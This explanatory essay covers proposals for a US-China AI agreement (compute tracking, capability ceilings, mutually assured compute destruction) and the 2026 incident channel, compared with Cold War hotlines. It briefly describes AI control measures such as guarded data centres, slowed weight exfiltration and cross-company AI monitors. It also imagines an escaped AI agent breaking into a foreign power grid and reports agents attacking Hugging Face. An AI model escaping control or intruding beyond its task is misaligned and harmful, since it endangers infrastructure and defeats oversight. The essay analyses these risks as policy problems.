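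2. Companies adopt total research transparency, which covers their work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend). Data centres that serve customers stay private.
3. Companies in several countries can catch up with the leaders, so that no company or government has AI far beyond everyone else's.
4. If the agreement collapses, the parties destroy the compute built since it began.

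Followers would need little extra help to catch up, because they could read the leaders' research while the leaders moved more slowly. Destroying new compute is meant to keep chips from accumulating during the delay. Otherwise, countries that returned to racing years later might have ten or even 100 times as much compute and would race faster than before.

The agreement would start with the United States and China and later include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain.

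### Tracking the chips

Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's writing, explains the checks in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. Both governments order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and both send inspectors to the factories.
2. They trace existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and manufacturers' sales records lead to many of the others.
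3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other country's auditors may inspect.
4. The auditors confirm that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it.

The team estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips this way. Alexander thinks new chips would be easy to control, since the few companies and factories involved are in the United States, China or countries that depend on them. That is reasonable for TSMC's chips, but controlling Chinese chips would require Beijing to let American inspectors into factories now closed to foreigners, which would be one of the largest concessions in the agreement.

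The equipment itself looks cheap. 80,000 Hours puts the initial cost at less than $10 billion and says the equipment would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. For a site like Huawei's at Horinger, which cost about $6.4 billion, that would be $6 million to $64 million.

The larger uncertainty is how soon the equipment could be ready. Alexander expects it to take one or two years. Harack and colleagues thought states would need five years of serious effort before they could verify rules about computation. If they are right and governments don't start until a deal in 2029, the equipment will not be ready until about 2034. Plan A therefore depends on engineers doing much of the work before any president decides to use it, and Kokotajlo urges companies to begin now.

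### A pause, then a rising ceiling

The scenario's timetable runs as follows:

- **2028 or 2029:** An American president, alarmed by the speed of AI progress, proposes the agreement and China accepts. Frontier development stops for a couple of years, as Semafor describes it, while the parties prepare the checks.
- **2030:** The monitoring infrastructure is in place.
- **Early 2030s:** Companies train more capable models under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount.
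- **Mid-2030s:** The parties hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts, and use AI systems of that level to work on alignment.
- **About 2040:** If the alignment work has succeeded, development of superintelligence begins. If it has not, the pause can continue indefinitely.

During the long pause, safety would depend mainly on control, which means keeping an AI system from doing serious damage even if it tries to. The systems would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. Other companies' AI systems would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people.

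Alexander also argues against going too slowly. Arms control agreements tend to collapse, a hidden project would have more time to catch up, and better chips and algorithms might eventually let a university-sized cluster train a dangerous model. He therefore wants the parties to get what they need from the agreement within a decade or two.

### What companies would still compete over

OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others would continue to train and sell models. They could compete on price, speed, reliability, privacy and how well they adapted a model to a customer's work. The governments would cap growth at one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade scheme for compute, fixing the total and letting companies buy and sell shares of it.

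Under Plan A, companies could no longer win by keeping a better training method secret or by reaching a new level of ability years before anyone else. These are the main advantages they compete for today. The parties would also ban the release of weights for more advanced models and want publicly available models to be bad at AI research. A company like DeepSeek, which has built its reputation on open weights, would have to change its business.

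One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that private companies would survive. The reader argued that a government that believed superintelligence was close and dangerous would take the companies over, and that a government that did not believe this would have no reason to make a deal with China. The second claim is too strong, because a government could want an agreement about cyberattacks or accidents without expecting superintelligence. The first claim is more troubling for Plan A, because the plan's limits are so strict that only a very frightened government would accept them.

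### How new compute could be destroyed

Plan A offers two ways to make new compute vulnerable. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new chips. Each could also build data centres where the other could easily reach them. American companies would put new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese companies would put theirs in Canada, next to the United States. If the agreement failed, each side could destroy its rival's data centres without attacking the rival's homeland and, ideally, without killing anyone.

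The paper calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles MAIM, the sabotage standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, except that each country would deliberately make its new chips vulnerable to destruction by its rival.

Mongolia's electricity grid is far too small to power these sites today. The team answers that AI companies will have to build new power stations wherever they go, so they might as well build them in Mongolia. Mongolia and Canada would also have to agree to host sites that another country might bomb.

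Destroying chips would undo only part of the progress. Suppose the world has 200 million H100-equivalents when the agreement begins and 2 billion when it fails. If the parties destroy the 1.8 billion new ones, they return to the original number but keep the better algorithms and probably copies of the better models. Under Plan A, most progress should therefore come from more compute and as little as possible from new algorithms, which researchers can't unlearn.

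### Two designs that restrict competition more

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement, also led by the United States and China, that would halt work towards superintelligence until it could continue safely. The agreement would restrict the scale of training and dangerous AI research, but people could keep using current, safe applications. The researchers accept that the world would forgo useful AI abilities, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections might leak secrets, but they consider an AI race worse.

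The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the international consortium that began building communications satellites in 1964. Member countries would develop frontier AI together and ban frontier training outside the project. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes a similar arrangement, in which some kinds of advanced development would be illegal outside the joint project. Intelsat members had votes according to their investment, so the United States held a majority at first. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival network. An AI project on those terms might have similar trouble attracting China.

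| | Who develops frontier AI | Who observes | Who can stop work | What is left to the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | Competing companies, under a shared ceiling | Both governments, and the public for research | Each government at home, and the rival by destroying new compute | Training, sales, prices and services |
| **MIRI agreement** | Nobody, until it is safe | The coalition's inspectors | The coalition's members, under common limits | Current models and their uses |
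| **Intelsat-style project** | One joint project | The members, who must also watch for training elsewhere | The project's members together | Work below the frontier |

MacAskill's project comes closest to central control, because its members would share one developer. The MIRI agreement doesn't need a shared developer, but its halt requires a much more exact count of chips than Plan A needs while declared companies keep improving their AI.

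### A hidden project

In the team's model, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world would have 200 million at the start of 2029, about half of them for AI research. By the earlier calculation for hidden clusters, the covert project could do about three times Grok 4's training computation in 90 days, which makes it serious by present standards. The 500,000 figure is plausible because it is below Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips already smuggled into China.

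The authors argue that the secret project would be too slow to matter. Its owner would have 1/200 as many chips as the declared researchers, and Alexander reports that it would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. This reduces the temptation to cheat in the earlier game. If rushing in secret is worth 3.2 instead of 4, being careful is the better choice whenever the chance of detection is above 1/11.

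If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, they would make up for a 200-fold shortage of chips in roughly five years (3^5 = 243). Declared developers would normally use the same methods to stay ahead, but during the pause in the mid-2030s they would be held at the ceiling while the hidden project kept advancing. If the parties halved the pace of algorithmic progress, the hidden project would need nearly ten years. So "more than a decade" is believable only if the parties slow algorithmic progress to less than half its recent rate, or find the project first.

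Plan A assumes that detection will improve, and that reliable lie detectors and better monitoring will rule out hidden projects by 2040. This is optimistic, since the technology does not exist. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects and says that team members had different intuitions about them.

### A sudden algorithmic advance

In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let a model learn on the job from relatively little data. Because all research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world notice quickly. The method would be very valuable commercially, but it would undermine safety checks that rely on testing a model before release, and it would help any hidden project.

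Chinese regulators think the method is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and after bargaining and threats from both, Xi agrees to ban it if the United States does too.

Publication gives other countries early warning, but every hidden project can also learn from it which method to try, and a ban cannot take that information back. Publication is also intended to discourage such discoveries, because a company has less reason to pay for research that its rivals can copy. One author has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulators.

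Governments can control factories and chips much more easily than ideas, and a critic of the plan thinks regulators could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most. In the calculation above, that gives a hidden project just under ten years. The critic imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a better training dataset. American officials ask questions, but by the time they get anywhere, European and American companies have copied the technique and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a small improvement.

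### A government that protects its own company

Under Plan A, the rival country has equipment in the company's data centre, and foreign researchers can read the company's work. To hide a forbidden training run, the company would therefore need more than a false certificate from its regulator. It would have to deceive the rival as well, for example by disguising forbidden research as permitted work or leaving crucial details out of its papers.

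A government could instead protect its company openly, by declaring its work safe. Chinese regulators do this in the continual learning example, and Plan A has no formal way to settle the dispute. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that the plan has detailed rules for monitoring and destroying compute but almost none for deciding how countries may use it. In the scenario, the parties ban what most nations consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The critic replies that countries sign agreements partly to escape such bargaining, as World Trade Organization members do when they accept its procedure for settling disputes.

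One author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He added that transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present even if countries handled everything else case by case. That may be true once an agreement exists, but a government deciding whether to sign would want to know what happens between a complaint and the loss of its data centres. A small joint commission, like the one that settled inspection disputes under the INF Treaty, could at least handle technical questions, though it could not overrule either country.

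### A breakdown in relations

Kokotajlo does not expect a treaty alone to hold the arrangement together. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compares Plan A with cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Hundreds of officials on each side would talk constantly, as the wartime allies' staffs did even while the Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb project.

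That comparison suggests that enemies can cooperate, but that their cooperation may not last, since the wartime alliance soon gave way to the Cold War. If American and Chinese relations broke down in the same way, the plan would have to rely on the threat to new compute instead of trust.

The same critical essay gives several reasons why that threat might fail. Radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, but a government would have to rely on a panel of disagreeing experts to judge whether its rival had started a dangerous AI project. It might therefore hesitate too long or act on a mistaken judgment. A government might also use the weapon for another purpose. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by destroying both countries' new compute. Chinese leaders might also worry that an erratic American president would use the weapon over something unrelated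 to AI.

These are strong objections, and they get stronger as the plan succeeds. In the early 2030s, losing the new data centres would be an expensive setback. Once most of the economy runs on them, disabling them would be closer to an act of war, so the threat would be harder to believe as a response to a minor breach. The parties could make it more credible by agreeing on partial penalties, such as switching off one data centre for a month.

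### Too restrictive, or too weak

Semafor reported that AI accelerationists, who want faster development, had criticised the plan and dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the scenario, the world economy grows by about 85 per cent in a single year in the early 2030s. Alexander argues that this would give accelerationists more growth than most of them predict. His argument answers the charge that Plan A would mean stagnation, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that AI can produce such growth, or who thinks the danger is small enough to go even faster.

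*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that optical taps would give governments physical access to nearly everything people ask AI systems to do. The plan allows services that keep no record of customers' requests, but caps them at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could offer a partial privacy guarantee, and up to 100 billion would offer none, so at those limits only about one chip in a million would come with the full guarantee. The ban on advanced open-weight models would also prevent people from running them on machines they control.

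In reply, the author asked whether surveillance would be any less dangerous on the other paths, which would have fewer frontier companies and less public knowledge of how they train their models. He also said that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights and with many more private services. Since the authors think the plan can do without these restrictions, governments that want the agreement would do well to drop or loosen them. The risk that a government later abandons its privacy rules would remain, because the taps would already be in place.

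Other critics want stricter limits. One argues that merely regulating research will do little to prevent extinction, and wants to punish researchers for sharing advances in AI. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions might help but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that he was open to them if there was enough political will. Another critic wants to destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make new ones, so that if the agreement collapsed, countries would spend 10 to 20 years rebuilding instead of racing immediately.

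Kokotajlo thought that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better. His main worry was that a country hiding 100,000 chips might gain a decisive advantage if all the others had been destroyed, whereas it would gain little if the world still had many declared chips. The critic answered that it would be harder for a secret AI system to take over a world without large data centres and robot factories. Both points are plausible. The scenario describes a long shutdown, called Plan S, as a serious alternative, so the disagreement is more about whether governments could sustain a shutdown for decades than about the danger.

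### Whether either government would sign

The authors expect China to accept because it is behind, shares American fears about AI, and would be better off with an enforced tie than a loss. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Chinese leaders may not believe an American lead of about eight months will become decisive, especially when China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and many other technologies that AI will need. One of the plan's authors agreed that this would weaken China's motive, but argued that the United States would want a deal more if China were catching up.

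Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan would give China access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If the United States instead kept a decisive lead, China would regard the agreement as containment. Better verification cannot resolve this conflict, because the two countries disagree about what to verify.

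Friedman's objection fits the American debate in 2026, when even Amodei wants to keep the export controls. An agreement might be possible if both governments became unsure who would win, or if an accident frightened them more than the prospect of losing a lead. The first condition is itself dangerous, because in the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, close rivals are often the most tempted to cut corners.

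Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. One early measure would require a company to use 80 per cent of its compute for customers and at most 20 per cent for research and development. That limit would have left OpenAI with about 350,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025. The United States could act without waiting for a treaty, but it would give up some of its lead before China had promised anything in return.

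## What the United States and China have agreed to tell each other

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits. This is much less than Plan A, which would put each country's auditors inside the other's data centres.

The channel is for notification, the weakest form of shared observation, in which each side chooses what to report and nobody checks it. In the dialogue, the two governments may also explain to each other how they test models for dangerous abilities. Neither amounts to verification, because a government could report every accident and share all its tests while secretly training a model it had promised not to train.

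In the earlier game, notification barely raises the chance of detecting a breach, because cheaters do not report themselves. But it could reduce false alarms, such as an accident that looks like an attack. If a warning channel cut the rate of false alarms from 25% to 5%, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 50% to about 37%, so the two countries could maintain an agreement with weaker monitoring.

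### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames this mainly on the talks being run by diplomats and White House officials who had neither technical expertise in frontier models nor authority over them.

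President Trump visited Beijing for a summit in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to the Asia Society.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue and said it came under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

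Xi came to Washington later that week. Both governments then announced the incident channel and the dialogue, with the next exchange due by November.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two governments were building a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). He also expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A week later, the public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

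Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government announced that the incident channel was working.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the next exchange as due that month, so the Shenzhen summit apparently did not count as the promised round. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the meeting happened or what it produced, and officials may have met privately or postponed it. UDN gave the agreed deadline as the end of the year, so a December round would still meet it. Trump and Xi are due to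 meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

### Where the two accounts differ

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the technology** | "Super intelligence", which the White House says both leaders agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" |
| **Shenzhen meeting** | AI must not take major military actions by itself | Both countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control |
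| **Global rules** | No drift towards global governance | The UN should be the main channel |

The most important difference between the accounts is over Shenzhen. Bessent described a specific military commitment, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included it. China's foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. Xi's words about human control are broad enough to include the commitment Bessent described, so the accounts do not contradict each other, but China could later deny having accepted any military limit.

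Even as Bessent describes it, the commitment is vague. It could allow a commander to approve a whole operation and let AI choose every target, or it could require a commander to approve each strike. Neither government has explained which it means or how anyone would check compliance.

Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But at the Shenzhen summit he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. The two statements are consistent if he wants each country to write its own rules.

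### An American agent in a Chinese power grid

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself, and the agent escapes and enters the control system of a Chinese electricity grid. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, warns that in such a case it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

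If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese system, the company would have to notice and then tell Washington. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that they were probably responsible. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, which is far too slow for a crisis, and a break-in that injures nobody might not count as one of those incidents. China could easily discover the intrusion before the American government knew about it. The channel should therefore let China ask whether the agent is American and require a first answer within hours, even if it is only that officials are still checking.

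Both sides also need to know which events to report. The White House fact sheet on the September summit does not define "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash. If it covers every attempted break-in, important warnings will get lost among thousands of others. A workable definition might cover any AI system that has, or may have, entered the other country's critical infrastructure without its owner's permission.

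The hardest problem is making the warning believable, because an attacker could also call its attack an accident. Suppose Chinese officials initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect the United States to report 90 per cent of accidents, and to pass off 60 per cent of attacks as accidents. When they receive a warning, the chance that they are facing an attack falls only from 50 to 40 per cent:

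0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4

A warning is more convincing if it includes information an attacker would want to withhold. American officials could list every machine the agent had entered, including some that China had not yet found, and explain how to block the agent. If they would do this in 90 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of attacks, a Chinese estimate of a 50 per cent chance of an attack would fall to 10 per cent. The list would reveal something about the agent's methods, but much less than inspecting the company would.

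A channel also makes silence more suspicious. With the first set of numbers, the chance of an attack rises to 80 per cent if no warning arrives. An honest government whose company had not noticed the escape would look guilty, so the channel could make this crisis worse. Faster reporting from companies to their own governments would reduce that danger.

Each country also needs someone competent to answer the message. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that the officials with power are not the ones who understand frontier models. Bessent leads the American side, but his staff is small and the Treasury has little experience of AI. CAISI, the American testing centre, knows the models better but cannot give companies orders. China has no agency clearly responsible for judging the risks of frontier models. The staff on each end would need technical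 experts on call and the authority to demand answers from a company at night.

### What earlier hotlines did

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct teleprinter link the following year. Operators exchanged test messages every hour so that they would notice any fault before a crisis.

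The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American carriers launched aircraft to help it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why. The Soviet navy had ships near the American fleet, so it could check his message against what the aircraft did. An AI warning is harder to check, because the receiving country may see only unfamiliar software in its network.

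In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. They also promised to report interference with their missile warning systems. An AI agreement could borrow that wording, particularly "unexplained", which allows a government to warn the other before it knows the cause.

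In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, after years of dangerous manoeuvres between their warships. It set rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, and officers from both navies met each year to review what had gone wrong. Dangerous encounters became less common, although other improvements in relations may have contributed. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly, and that these annual meetings are a good model. American and Chinese staff could review small AI incidents and rehearse larger ones.

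The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government may refuse a call to show its anger or because it has not decided what to say. Duty officers allowed to exchange technical facts would be less exposed to such politics than ministers are.

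### Talking without slowing down

American officials want a dialogue that leaves development unrestricted. Bessent called the leading American laboratories "our shield" against dangerous foreign AI and said they must keep their lead, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue but rejects what he calls "a globalist scheme of control". If the government relies on these laboratories to defend against foreign AI, it has a reason to hide how capable they are, which will limit what it tells China.

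Some of the clearest Chinese objections to slowing AI development come from experts rather than official statements. Gao Wen, a member of a national AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong that development matters most and that regulators should focus on systems that could exceed their designed limits. Gong Ke, director of an institute for AI strategy, recommended safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gong's proposal is compatible with Bessent's channel. Opponents of a slowdown in both countries can accept notification because it does not restrict their own developers.

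Official Chinese criticism focuses on export controls. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper, accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. On 4 December, a foreign ministry spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. This dispute could damage the AI talks because they are part of the trade consultations. The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported. Moving the incident channel out of the trade talks would help protect it if the truce collapses.

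LaRoche considers a hotline "a step in the right direction". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The Asia Society expects the two countries to spend at least one or two years putting together several smaller arrangements, starting with ones on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Asia Society's forecast seems the most realistic, provided the two governments do more than announce the channel.

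### Sharing tests

The two governments could learn more about frontier models by exchanging test methods than by exchanging incident reports, but secrecy makes this difficult. Under an American executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to test a model for dangerous cyber abilities before release. The benchmark for these tests is classified, so American officials could not easily show it to China. Tests of whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons may be a better start, because neither country wants other states or terrorists to get that help. Officials would still have to discuss the methods without revealing the dangerous answers.

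A network of national AI institutes already does some of this work among friendlier governments. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, launched it in November 2024. They have jointly tested the same models to find out why testers in different countries get different results. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not among the founders, though it has since formed its own association of AI safety institutions. The network could publish common methods for Chinese testers to use as well, which would make later results easier to compare. It has no right to inspect a company or demand an unreleased model.

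The UN offers a forum that includes both countries. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is separate from the advisory board that wrote *Verification of Frontier AI*. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, although the United States voted against the appointments. The members serve as individual experts and summarise the evidence on AI each year without recommending policies. Their first report was due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026.

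China prefers to work through the UN, which helps the panel. The panel's reports could give countries outside the US-China talks a common account of the risks. But its mandate excludes military AI, and it has no power to obtain company records. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese power grid, the two governments would have to decide within hours whether to believe each other, and the panel could study the published evidence only months later.
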